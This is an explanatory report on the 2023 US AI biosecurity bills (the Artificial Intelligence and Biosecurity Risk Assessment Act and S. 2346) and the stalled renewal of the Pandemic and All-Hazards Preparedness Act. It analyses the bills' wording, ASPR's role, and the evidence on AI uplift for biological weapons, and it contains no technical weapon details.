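# AI Biosecurity Bills and the Failed Renewal of the US Pandemic Preparedness Law, 2023–2024

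## The preparedness law, its HHS office and the concern about AI in 2023

The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) is a 2006 US law that organizes the federal response to health emergencies: disease outbreaks, natural disasters, and attacks with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) runs most of its programs. Congress renewed the law in 2013 and again in 2019, and many provisions of the 2019 version ran only until 30 September 2023.

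In July 2023, as committees in both chambers worked on the next renewal, Senators Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced two bills on artificial intelligence (AI). One would have told HHS to assess whether AI could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons, and the other to write a strategy for AI threats to public health. Both senators sat on the committee that handles PAHPA, and the renewal was the most likely way for their proposals to become law. The committee adopted a weaker provision for a study of the subject. Congress then let the September deadline pass. Negotiators' December 2024 renewal package listed no section on AI, and Congress dropped the package. By August 2026 it had still not passed a renewal.

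### The law of 2006 and its renewals

PAHPA rearranged older programs at least as much as it created new ones. Congress had already passed laws on health emergencies in 2000, in 2002 after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, and in 2004, when Project BioShield provided $5.6 billion over ten years to guarantee a market for vaccines and drugs that had no ordinary buyers. Responsibility was still unclear when Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf Coast in 2005. The National Disaster Medical System, which sends medical teams to disasters, had moved from HHS to the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003. According to *The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (P.L. 109-417)*, a 2007 report by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, investigators found that emergency managers at Homeland Security had deployed the teams without the knowledge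 or involvement of HHS staff. In the same period, a new strain of avian influenza was spreading across Europe and Asia, and members of Congress feared a pandemic.

President George W. Bush signed PAHPA on 19 December 2006. The law put HHS in charge of the federal public health and medical response to emergencies and returned the medical teams to the department. It created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays for late-stage development of medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs, tests and devices that protect people in such emergencies). It also required HHS to publish a National Health Security Strategy every four years, setting out the emergencies the department expects and how it plans to meet them.

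Each renewal addressed issues raised by the last emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025), the 2013 law followed the H1N1 influenza pandemic, which had mainly affected children, and so added provisions on children's medical needs. It also added a title on the Food and Drug Administration's handling of countermeasures, and let states temporarily reassign certain public health staff during a declared emergency. The 2019 law followed outbreaks of Ebola and Zika and brought in several infectious disease programs at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The proposed 2023 renewal was likewise largely a response to COVID-19, but its AI proposals did not stem from a past emergency.

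### What ASPR does

ASPR stands for both an official, the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, and the agency that official leads, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024) notes that HHS made the agency a full operating division in February 2023, after its role had grown during the COVID-19 pandemic. Congress created an assistant secretary for public health emergencies in 2002, and PAHPA later renewed and renamed the position, although a blog post by ASPR (2026) for the 25th anniversary of September 11 credits PAHPA with establishing the position.

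ASPR and the CDC run most PAHPA programs. ASPR's programs include the medical teams, the Hospital Preparedness Program's grants to help hospitals prepare for disasters, and the Strategic National Stockpile. The stockpile holds products for particular threats, such as smallpox vaccine, and general supplies, such as protective equipment. It was first used in an emergency on September 11, 2001, when medicines and supplies reached New York within seven hours.

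ASPR's work bears most directly on AI at an earlier stage, when officials decide which threats to prepare for. A coordinating body called the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise oversees this stage. HHS set it up in 2006, and Congress wrote it into law in 2019. ASPR (2026) describes the process in a post on countermeasures. The Department of Homeland Security works with intelligence agencies to judge what adversaries might do deliberately, while specialists in human and animal health consider where a new disease might emerge. Officials combine these judgments with estimates of whether each threat could cause a public health emergency, and the worst become priority threats. The National Institutes of Health then supports early research on countermeasures, BARDA takes promising products through advanced development, the Food and Drug Administration reviews them, and the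 stockpile stores some of them.

Funding limits how far down the list of threats preparation can go. ASPR estimates that preparing for all the priority threats would cost $66.9 billion over five years, and projects a shortfall of $33.5 billion if funding stays at its 2026 level. An error in the ranking is therefore expensive. The ranking would have to change if AI changed who could make a dangerous agent or which agents could be made, so it was reasonable to give that question to ASPR.

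### Authorizations, end dates and legislative vehicles

Congress sets policy and provides money in separate laws. An authorization creates a program and defines what an agency may do, while an appropriation allows the agency to spend, usually for one year. PAHPA is an authorization, so even a complete renewal would not by itself have provided any funding.

Many authorizations also name the years for which Congress may fund a program, which gives them end dates. Tollestrup (2016), in *Spending on Unauthorized Programs*, testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, traces this practice to a struggle between congressional committees. Early authorizations were mostly permanent, and Congress settled the details of spending in annual appropriations. When the appropriations committees grew stronger in the 1920s, the committees that write policy tried to regain some influence by writing funding limits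 into their laws, and later limits on the number of years. Expiring authorizations gave them regular opportunities to review and change programs.

A program can usually continue after its funding authorization expires. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* explains that Congress can keep it going by appropriating more money, unless the law forbids it. Tollestrup cites Congressional Budget Office counts of 45 laws with expired funding authorizations for fiscal year 1988 and 256 for fiscal year 2016. For a few PAHPA provisions, however, the power itself ends on the expiration date. These include the rule on reassigning state staff and the authorizations for several advisory committees.

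PAHPA's authorizations run for about five years, and Congress renews them by passing a reauthorization law. *Pathway to PAHPA Reauthorization* (Pinn, 2023), written for the National Health Council, describes these renewals as routine and typically bipartisan. The first one was late. It came in March 2013, although the 2006 law had authorized funding only through fiscal year 2011. A missed deadline in 2023 therefore did not, on its own, mean that the law was in unusual trouble.

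Small bills rarely get their own debate and vote, so their sponsors try to attach them to a legislative vehicle, a larger bill that Congress is likely to pass. A renewal with a known deadline and support in both parties is close to ideal. Congress used PAHPA this way from the start. Senators and representatives had introduced several bills to repair Project BioShield, and in December 2006 Congress added BioShield provisions to PAHPA just before passing it.

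The PREVENT Pandemics Act, a set of reforms after COVID-19, is a more recent and larger example. Sekar (2023), in *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)*, reports that the Senate committee's version drew on 41 bills and the ideas of 35 senators. That bill also had to be attached to a larger one, and it became law in December 2022 as part of a spending act. It left most of PAHPA's 2023 end dates unchanged, so PAHPA still needed a separate renewal.

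The Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) and the House Energy and Commerce Committee controlled that renewal. Bernie Sanders chaired HELP, with Bill Cassidy as the senior Republican, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers chaired Energy and Commerce, with Frank Pallone as the senior Democrat. To be included in the renewal, a proposal had to pass each committee's markup, the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on it, or be added later in negotiations between the two chambers.

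Besides the AI study, the HELP Committee's bill included Markey's language on extreme weather and on gene synthesis, the making of DNA to order, according to the Office of Senator Edward Markey's *HELP Committee Advances Senator Markey's Provisions to Guard Against Health Risks* (2023). In a November letter to the leaders of both committees, *Using PAHPA to Address Biosecurity Threats* (2023), the Institute for Progress, a think tank that endorsed the AI risk assessment bill, urged them to address biosecurity as well as public health. The Paragon Health Institute wanted a narrower law, and in a policy brief before the deadline it advised Congress to leave out anything beyond preparedness and response. An AI provision could fall on either side of that line, because PAHPA had covered biological attacks from the beginning but not the supervision of computer models.

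### Why AI entered the 2023 renewal

Some members of Congress were worried about AI and biosecurity before chatbots became famous. In October 2022, Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote to the National Security Advisor and the White House science office about the subject (DataGuidance, *Congresswoman Eshoo sends letter to the NSA and OSTP on AI*). Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished two kinds of risk. Chatbots built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, can explain technical material to people without training, and so might increase the number of people able to do harm. Biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help specialists design proteins and other molecules, could extend what experts can do and make the worst case worse. Sandbrink also expected the two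 kinds of system to interact, since a chatbot might help a beginner use a design tool. He called the risks "still largely speculative" and asked for studies comparing AI systems with ordinary use of the internet.

The evidence on chatbots that reached Congress was thin. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which three small groups without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots for help with causing a pandemic. They found the answers alarming and concluded that chatbots would make dangerous knowledge accessible to many more people. They also wrote that this was a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment, and that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through the whole process. The participants had already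 heard experts lecture on biological risk. As Sandbrink pointed out, no comparison group attempted the task using only the internet, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots had added.

Joe Manchin, who chaired the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, opened a hearing in September 2023 by repeating the paper's main findings almost word for word and placing the paper in the record. He did not mention its caveats (Manchin, 2023, *Chairman Manchin's Opening Statement During a Full Committee Hearing*).

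By then Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had given a Senate Judiciary panel a similar warning (The Washington Times, 2023). Later evidence is stronger because studies such as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) directly test how much chatbots help novices.

The standard example for design tools was a 2022 experiment, described by Kuiken (2023) in *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences*, a report for Congress. A drug-discovery company found that its design model could propose toxic compounds as well as medicines, though it made none of the toxic compounds. Kuiken cautions that a design on a computer is far from a working substance, since someone would still have to produce it and show that it behaved as predicted.

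The sponsors did not keep the two concerns separate. *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (2023), an announcement from Senator Edward Markey's office, cited no particular study. It referred to growing warnings that AI might let malicious actors "design dangerous weapons with limited technical knowledge", which merges the concern about helping beginners with the concern about giving experts new powers. Eshoo, who introduced the House version of the risk assessment bill with Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, emphasized design. Her statement, in Vote Smart's *Reps. Eshoo, Crenshaw Introduce Bill to Address AI Threats on Biosecurity*, warned of new lethal agents and the return of old ones. The distinction affects how an assessment is carried out. Measuring what chatbots add requires watching beginners work with and without them, whereas judging a design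 tool requires specialists who can tell whether its designs would function.

### Timeline, July 2023 to November 2026

The entries for 2026 draw on ASPR's post on countermeasures and on the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

- **18 July 2023:** Markey and Budd introduce their two AI bills in the Senate.
- **July 2023:** The Energy and Commerce Committee approves two House renewal bills, H.R. 4420 and H.R. 4421.
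- **20 July 2023:** The HELP Committee approves its renewal bill, S. 2333, including a study of AI by the National Academies.
- **30 September 2023:** Many PAHPA provisions expire.
- **30 October 2023:** President Joe Biden issues an executive order on AI.
- **March 2024:** Congress extends seven PAHPA provisions to 31 December 2024.
- **December 2024:** A draft spending law includes a PAHPA renewal; Congress passes the final version without it.
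- **2025:** Budd and Markey reintroduce the strategy bill as S. 501.
- **March 2025:** Congress extends seven provisions again, to 30 September 2025.
- **July 2026:** The White House releases a policy on high-risk life sciences research.
- **August 2026:** ASPR describes the PAHPA renewal as still before Congress.
- **5 November 2026:** The White House releases a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA.
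- **16 November 2026:** The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has enacted no broad regulatory law on AI in biology.

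## The Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act

The bill, which would have made ASPR responsible for assessing AI, consists of a short title and one new subsection of existing law. Eshoo and Crenshaw introduced it in the House on 18 July 2023. Markey and Budd announced the Senate version the same day, but the Congressional Record (2023) lists that version, S. 2399, as introduced on 19 July and referred to the HELP Committee. The committee marked up the PAHPA renewal on 20 July.

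The House bill is H.R. 4704, according to its official text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023). A notice from the law firm Akin Gump, *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023), instead gives the number as H.R. 4702. Besides Crenshaw, the co-sponsors on LegiScan's page for the bill (2023) include the Democrats David Trone and Dean Phillips and the Republican Marcus Molinaro.

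The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which referred it to its Health Subcommittee on 21 July. Congress Docket's pages show no later action on the House bill (2023) and none on the Senate bill after 19 July. Neither committee voted on it as a separate bill, and both versions expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Two drafts and two official titles

Senators Budd and Markey posted different drafts of the bill on their websites. Budd's copy of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) has the file number TAM23C61 and the heading "Regular assessment of emerging risks". Its official title is ungrammatical, describing a bill "to require the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response shall conduct" assessments. Markey's copy has the file number TAM23C66, a grammatical title and the heading "Assessment of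 emerging risks of artificial intelligence".

The House bill has the same heading and garbled title as Budd's copy. The title of S. 2399 in the Congressional Record matches the one in Markey's copy. The corrected draft has the higher number, so the Senate's drafters most likely corrected the text after the House sponsors had taken their copy.

These differences do not change the duty, because the operative words are identical in both drafts and in the House bill. The word "regular" in the House heading might have mattered a little, since a court or an ASPR lawyer could have read it as a sign that Congress wanted repeated assessments, but the subsection itself sets no frequency. Both official titles also mention "other emerging technology fields", but the operative text does not, so ASPR would have been required to assess only AI.

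### The link to ASPR's existing duties

Section 2811 of the Public Health Service Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, creates the post of Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response (ASPR) and lists its duties. In the 2019 renewal of PAHPA, Congress added a duty called "Threat awareness" as paragraph (b)(4)(I). Under it, ASPR works with the heads of the CDC, national intelligence, Homeland Security and Defense, the President's national security adviser and other relevant officials to maintain "a current assessment of national security threats". ASPR uses the assessment to guide preparation for anything that could cause a public health emergency.

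The bill would have added a subsection (h) that begins "In carrying out subsection (b)(4)(I)", so AI would have become a required topic in an assessment that ASPR already had to maintain, with the same agencies contributing. ASPR could already have studied AI under the 2019 paragraph, but that paragraph lets officials decide which threats deserve attention, and the bill would have required them to cover AI. Neither the paragraph nor the proposed subsection has an end date, so the duty would have outlasted the PAHPA provisions that expired in September 2023.

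The drafters seem to have borrowed their wording from subsection (f) of the same section, which Congress also added in 2019. Subsection (f) requires ASPR, "in carrying out" its work on countermeasures, to "implement strategic initiatives or activities to address threats" such as pandemic influenza. The AI bill repeats most of that phrase, but it introduces its list of activities with "may include" instead of "shall include". It also authorized no funding, whereas subsection (f) authorized $250 million a year for fiscal years 2019 through 2023.

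### What ASPR would have had to do

The bill requires ASPR to "conduct risk assessments and implement strategic initiatives or activities". These are meant to address whether advances in AI could help someone, deliberately or accidentally, develop "novel pathogens, viruses, bioweapons, or chemical weapons". The bill gives open-source models (which anyone may download and run) and large language models as examples. It does not name biological design tools, though its general wording is broad enough to include them.

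The borrowed phrase fits badly here, because addressing *whether* a threat exists means only answering a question. On a literal reading, even the compulsory "initiatives" might have amounted to more research, with no obligation to act on the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023), the official summary of the Senate bill, reads the bill more generously, as requiring ASPR to address the risks themselves. That is probably what the sponsors meant, since the official title refers to addressing "threats".

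The word "whether" also sets a low bar for the assessment, because almost any capable chatbot can contribute something to a biology project. Congress would learn very little from a bare yes. A useful assessment would measure how much a model adds to what a person could do with a search engine and a library, a comparison missing from the MIT classroom exercise. The bill would have allowed ASPR to make that comparison but would not have required it.

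The bill makes two further activities optional by listing them after the words "may include". The first is regular monitoring of and research into global catastrophic biological risks, meaning events in which biological agents cause sudden and extraordinary loss of life and lasting damage to governments, economies or international security. This clause does not mention AI or chemical weapons. The second is a summary of the risk assessment in the National Health Security Strategy.

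Public descriptions of the bill often missed its optional wording. Senator Budd's office wrote in *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats* that ASPR would "report to Congress", and Akin Gump's notice also described a required report. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, lists the summary as a requirement in its entry for the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*. The Congressional Research Service presents the summary only as an example of what ASPR might do, which is the better reading of "may". ASPR could have fully complied with the law by carrying out the assessment and keeping the results inside the government.

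### What the bill left out

The bill would have required ASPR to start work but set no deadline, so a committee could not have faulted it for missing one. By contrast, the Senate bill for an HHS strategy on AI threats gave the department 180 days, and the HELP Committee's renewal bill required HHS to seek a contract for a National Academies study within 45 days.

The bill also does not authorize any money. The appropriations committees could have funded the work anyway, but when Congress wants a certain sum spent on a task, it can specify the amount, as in subsection (f). Without a specified amount, the AI assessment would have competed for staff and funds with the stockpile, the hospital grants and everything else in ASPR's budget. The omission had a political advantage, since a bill that authorizes no spending is easier to add to a larger one.

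The bill did not define AI, although its companion, the U.S. Senate's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2023), took a definition from a 2018 defense law. The omission matters less than it would in a law that regulates companies, because firms need to know whether the rules apply to them. This bill gave duties only to ASPR, which could have set its own definition and revised it as the technology changed. The danger was that a cautious office would study the chatbots named in the bill and neglect specialist design tools, which were not mentioned.

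The bill's most serious gap is that it gives ASPR no power to compel access to private models. AGORA classes the bill as applying mainly to government rather than to the private sector, and no clause obliges a developer to do anything. ASPR could have downloaded and tested open-source models, and it could have bought ordinary access to commercial chatbots with their safeguards switched on. But it would have needed the developer's consent to test a model before release or without safeguards, and the developer could have refused or set conditions on what ASPR published. The assessment would therefore have been strongest on open models and weakest on the most advanced private ones. ASPR also could not have ordered a company to delay or change a model that it found dangerous.

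A right to inspect company models would have raised questions about trade secrets and enforcement that a preparedness law was poorly suited to settle, and it would have given the industry a reason to oppose the whole provision. Because the proposal was meant to pass as part of the PAHPA renewal, placing a duty only on a government office was a sensible but modest choice.

### When Congress would have seen the first results

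If Congress had passed the bill as part of a PAHPA renewal on 30 September 2023, and ASPR had reported only through the National Health Security Strategy, Congress would have waited between 27 and 39 months for its first summary and until 2030 for its second. The U.S. Code requires the strategy every four years beginning in 2018, so editions fell due in 2022 and 2026. The 2023–2026 edition was already in use when the sponsors introduced their bill. The first wait is given as a range because the law doesn't specify a month for the 2026 edition.

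HHS could have moved faster, since the same provision allows it to revise the strategy between editions. The provision does not require these revisions or set a date for them.

Four years is a long interval for a technology whose developers release new models every few months. A summary written in 2026 might have rested on tests of systems that nobody still used. The drafters had quicker channels available in existing law, most of them within section 2811 itself:

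| Existing channel | Who receives it | First date after 30 September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and plan for medical countermeasures, every two years | Congress and the public | 15 March 2024 |
| White House pandemic office's report on biological threats, every two years | The President, the HELP Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee | 29 June 2024 |
| ASPR's yearly hearings | The HELP Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee | By 30 September 2024 |
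| National Health Security Strategy, every four years | Congress | 2026 |

The countermeasures plan looks like the best fit. It must already describe the chemical and biological agents that may threaten the country, and its readers include the people who decide which vaccines and drugs to buy. One added sentence could have required it to include a section on AI, and the first results would have arrived within six months of enactment.

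The yearly hearings would have partly addressed the problem even under the bill as written. Congress created them in December 2022, and the suggested topics include ASPR's activities under paragraph (b)(4)(I), the paragraph the AI duty depended on. A member of either committee could have asked about the AI assessment during fiscal year 2024. But a hearing is a much weaker guarantee than a written report, because the chair of each committee can waive it for a year, and because the topics are only examples, so someone would have had to ask about the assessment.

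### The endorsements of July 2023

Four organizations backed the bill when the senators announced it: the Institute for Progress, the Federation of American Scientists, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University. In the announcement from Senator Edward Markey's office, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists argued that the government should identify threats early because they often come from new fields and in unexpected ways. Alec Stapp of the Institute for Progress pointed to the spread of life science technologies that can be used for good or harm, and said the bill would make the country more resilient to natural outbreaks and to accidental and engineered threats.

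The senators themselves made a similar case. Markey recalled that the government had been slow to deal with earlier technologies, and Budd wanted it to begin preparing before AI-made weapons appeared.

These are reasons for somebody in government to study the problem soon, but they do not explain why ASPR should do it or how a bill without a deadline would produce early warning. Kaushik called the bill a "critical investment", although it authorized no spending. The support still carries some weight because two of the four organizations specialize in health security or weapons of mass destruction, and they would probably have noticed if the question were foolish.

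### Whether ASPR was the right office

The public argument for placing this work elsewhere came more than two years after the bill. In December 2025, Pannu (2025), a researcher who tracks AI advances in biology, advised a House committee to rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. Pannu wanted Congress to let CAISI define the narrow group of biological models that pose a risk to society, so that assessors could concentrate on them. This was general advice on guarding against AI's harms, but if it is right, the bill's sponsors had picked an office that lacked the most important skill.

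ASPR's own planning documents only slightly support the objection. *Goal 5*, part of the agency's strategic plan for 2026 to 2029, lists the limited integration of digital health and AI among the problems that complicate efforts to protect public health. That passage is about biomedical research in general, so it is weak evidence about whether ASPR's staff could test a model.

There is a good case for ASPR. CAISI did not exist in July 2023, and paragraph (b)(4)(I) gives ASPR a coordinating role, so it could have asked other agencies or outside laboratories to run the tests. ASPR is also better placed than a body of AI specialists to work out what the results mean for the stockpile and vaccine development. However, the bill took this cooperation for granted. The paragraph names no officials from Commerce or Energy, although "other relevant Federal officials" would cover them. The strategy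 bill was more careful because it required HHS to consult people with an understanding of AI.

Two other objections come from comparing the bill with existing law, not from any opponent's public statement. One is that the bill might have duplicated other work. The White House pandemic office already had to report on current and emerging biological threats every two years, and the month before the bill appeared, Markey and Senator Gary Peters had asked the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, for a detailed assessment of the harms of generative AI. But the White House report did not have to cover AI, and the requested assessment was broad and might have treated biology briefly. A standing duty at ASPR would have overlapped slightly with both but filled a gap, provided that the three offices shared their findings.

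The other objection is that the findings could be dangerous to publish. The assessment might identify which model gives the most help with which agent, and the National Health Security Strategy is a public document. Section 2811 protects sensitive information only in the countermeasures plan and the budget plan, and the bill did not extend that protection to the AI assessment. General rules on classified information would still have applied, and officials could have given members the details in the closed sessions allowed after ASPR's yearly hearings. The bill's optional wording would also have let ASPR publish a vague summary, or none, if a fuller one would have helped an attacker. A better draft would have required a classified report to the two committees by a fixed date and left only the public version to ASPR's judgment.

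## The Senate bill for an HHS strategy on AI threats

Budd and Markey's other bill, S. 2346, included a deadline, which the Risk Assessment Act lacked. Its official text gives the HHS Secretary 180 days to send Congress a strategy for dealing with misuse of AI that threatens "national health security". Budd introduced the bill on 18 July 2023 with Markey as co-sponsor, and the Senate referred it to the HELP Committee. FedScoop, a government technology news site, described it as the broader of the two bills because it would have HHS plan a response as well as study a danger.

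### A cybersecurity strategy as the model

Most of the bill closely follows section 703 of the 2019 PAHPA renewal, U.S. Congress' *116th Congress Public Law 22*, which required HHS to write a strategy for cyberattacks that threaten public health. It repeats whole clauses of that section and adds a few new ones.

| | Cybersecurity strategy (2019 law) | AI strategy (S. 2346) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 18 months | 180 days |
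| Required consultation | None | Countermeasure developers and people who understand AI |
| Overall framework | No | Yes |
| HHS duties and goals, with metrics | Yes | Yes |
| Gaps in public health capabilities, and ways to close them | Yes | Yes |
| Ways to reduce named risks | No | Yes |
| Addition to ASPR's standing duties | Cyber incidents | Responses covered by the AI strategy |

According to Inside Cybersecurity's *HHS response office tasked with clarifying cybersecurity roles*, Congress ordered the older strategy to clarify cybersecurity roles after a controversial reorganization of the department's cyber-threat warning center. HHS could do much of that from its own files. The 2023 Senate bill would have required it to plan for a danger that nobody had measured, in about a third of the time.

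If Congress had enacted the bill on 30 September 2023, the strategy would have been due on 28 March 2024, at least 21 months before Congress might have received the first summary under the Risk Assessment Act. But that deadline would have fallen thirteen days after the due date of ASPR's two-year plan for medical countermeasures, and the next edition of that plan was not due until March 2026. ASPR also updates a five-year countermeasures budget each March, so a strategy delivered on the deadline could have influenced the 2025 update. HHS would have had to finish the strategy early, or share drafts internally, to affect the 2024 plans.

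### The five required contents

The first item is a "framework" for preparedness and response, but the bill does not define "framework". The second is a statement of the Secretary's duties and preparedness goals, with metrics of success. A metric might be the number of days public laboratories need to identify an unfamiliar virus. HHS would have chosen its own metrics, and the bill does not require HHS to report later on whether it met them.

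The third and fourth items are a list of gaps in public health capabilities and a set of strategies for closing them. The bill authorizes no money to close the gaps, but the list can still help the appropriations committees decide what to fund if it is specific enough to support cost estimates.

The fifth item, the most ambitious, would have required HHS to explain how to mitigate at least two risks of AI misuse: the development of biological weapons, and the design of viruses and bacteria that resist treatment. The Secretary could have added other risks.

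Resistance to treatment is a natural subject for HHS because a stockpiled drug is useless against a microbe designed to survive it. In the 2019 law, Congress had already allowed BARDA to support new countermeasures for threats that might become resistant to existing ones. An AI strategy could have helped BARDA decide how urgent that work was and which microbes to start with.

Preventing the development of weapons is mostly the responsibility of other departments. HHS helps regulate laboratories that hold certain dangerous agents, and it can attach conditions to the research it funds, but the bill gave it no authority over AI developers. A workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR 2026) called for several biosecurity strategies suited to different sectors rather than one. HHS could have written a good strategy for the health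 sector, but on weapons development it could have done little more than describe what it hoped other departments would do.

The bill also covers only "misuse", so it would not clearly apply to a well-meaning scientist who accidentally makes something dangerous with an AI tool. The Risk Assessment Act covered both accidents and deliberate acts. The Senate bill never mentions chemical weapons either, although Senator Budd's office described it as particularly concerned with "biological or chemical weapons". HHS could have included them as an additional risk but did not have to.

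### Consultation, the definition of AI and secrecy

The bill requires HHS to consult companies and others developing countermeasures, and people "with an understanding of artificial intelligence technologies". Consulting both groups is sensible because few people know both fields. The countermeasure developers have an interest in the outcome because they sell to the government, and a strategy that finds large gaps may lead to purchases. HHS may also consult others, including hospitals and state health departments, but the bill doesn't name them.

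For its definition of AI the bill refers to section 238(g) of the annual defense law for fiscal year 2019, which Congress passed in 2018. That definition has five alternatives, and a system needs to fit only one of them:

- It performs tasks in unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, or learns from data and improves.
- It solves tasks that call for human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action.
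- Its designers meant it to think or act like a human; neural networks are one example.
- It is a set of techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task.
- Its designers meant it to act rationally, pursuing goals by perceiving, reasoning and deciding.

Mark Dalton of R Street, a think tank, criticizes the definition in Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*. He argues that it might cover basic statistical models and ordinary automation, and points out that it predates current large language models. The wording's age does little harm here, because chatbots and biological design tools both learn from data and so fit the first alternative. The breadth is harmless in a bill that regulates no companies, and it would have kept HHS from ignoring design tools on a technicality.

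HHS would have had to give the strategy to the HELP Committee, the Energy and Commerce Committee and other relevant committees "in a manner that does not compromise national security", so it could have put sensitive findings in a classified document. This avoids a problem in the Risk Assessment Act, which suggested only a public strategy as an outlet for its findings. But the bill required no public version, so the hospitals and local health departments that would treat the victims of an attack might never have seen the plan. The U.S. Code handles this better for the countermeasures budget, which ASPR must both send to committees and publish, with the same protection for national security.

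### The amendment to ASPR's duties

The last part of the bill amends section 2811(b)(4)(D) of the Public Health Service Act, the paragraph that makes ASPR responsible for "integrated policy coordination and strategic direction" in health emergencies. Most short descriptions of the bill omit this amendment, including the announcement by Senator Budd's office and the summary in AGORA's *S. 2346 (Public Health Response to AI)*.

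The paragraph already covered federal responses to public health emergencies and incidents under the National Response Plan, the government's general plan for disasters, and federal responses under its plan for cyber incidents. Congress had added the cyber responses in 2019, in the same section that ordered the cybersecurity strategy. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, it rewrote the whole paragraph then. The new version specifies that ASPR's coordination applies "before, during, and following" emergencies, words missing from the corresponding part of the old one. S. 2346 would have added a third kind of federal response, those covered by the AI strategy.

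Without this amendment, HHS would have met its obligation by delivering one document. The bill does not require HHS to update the strategy, and a new Secretary could have ignored it. The amendment would have put a permanent official in charge of the responses described in the strategy indefinitely, so members of Congress could have asked that official years later whether the plan had been carried out. It would also have settled who was responsible, since the bill assigned the strategy to the Secretary, who could have given it to any part of HHS.

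The bill would probably have had a modest practical effect. If someone used AI to make a virus and released it, the outbreak would be a public health emergency, and ASPR would have to coordinate the response even without the bill. The cyber addition would have changed more, because an attack that shuts down hospital computers is less obviously a health emergency. For AI, the bill would have helped mainly before an attack, when there is no emergency requiring the agencies to work together.

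The new duty would also have given ASPR nothing to coordinate if HHS had produced a vague strategy with no specific responses. The existing paragraph refers to the National Response Plan "or any successor plan", so the duty survives when the government replaces the plan. The AI clause has no such phrase and refers only to the strategy that the bill itself orders. ASPR could reasonably have treated a revised edition as the same strategy, but three or four more words would have made clear that the duty still applied.

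### Whether a strategy can come before an assessment

Even if Congress had passed both bills together, the strategy would still have come first. Neither bill refers to the other. HHS could have used any early findings ASPR had on AI, but it would have had to submit the strategy even if ASPR had none.

Preparedness law usually follows the reverse order, with the threat assessed before the response is planned, as in ASPR's existing duty on threat awareness. Similarly, under Project BioShield, the Department of Homeland Security formally determines that an agent is a material threat, and HHS then decides which products to buy against it. The threat is assessed first because, when money is short, spending on a danger that turns out to be small leaves less for protection against a real one.

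The two concerns about AI also call for different preparations. If chatbots mainly help beginners, the country should expect more attempts with known agents, and it can buy more of the existing treatments. If design tools mainly help experts, attacks might stay rare but involve new agents, and methods for developing vaccines quickly are the better investment. In the autumn of 2023 HHS had little evidence for choosing between these, so a strategy written then would probably have recommended some of both.

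The argument for starting with the strategy is that an assessment may never be conclusive, and a government that waits for certainty will not have a plan when it needs one. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, gives an example from 2023. The H5N1 influenza virus had infected a father in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the President at once. Panjabi advised waiting because officials had agreed beforehand that they would act on sustained spread between people, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases.

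Panjabi wants to use the same method for AI and proposes three signals, each with a response. The first is evidence that a person without advanced training has used AI to solve laboratory problems that once required an expert's judgment, which would call for independent testing of models before release. The second is an order to a DNA supplier for a dangerous AI-designed sequence, or the use of such a sequence in an automated laboratory, which would call for ways to mark and trace the output of design tools. The third is proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work, which would call for wider screening by DNA suppliers and laboratories.

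This is a good argument for planning early, but it supports S. 2346 less than it seems to. Officials could choose the right signal for influenza because they already knew how an influenza pandemic starts. Somebody also has to look for Panjabi's signals, and two of the three depend on measuring what people can do with AI, which an assessment would do. The metrics in S. 2346 would instead have tracked the department's progress toward its own goals, and they could have improved every year while the danger grew faster.

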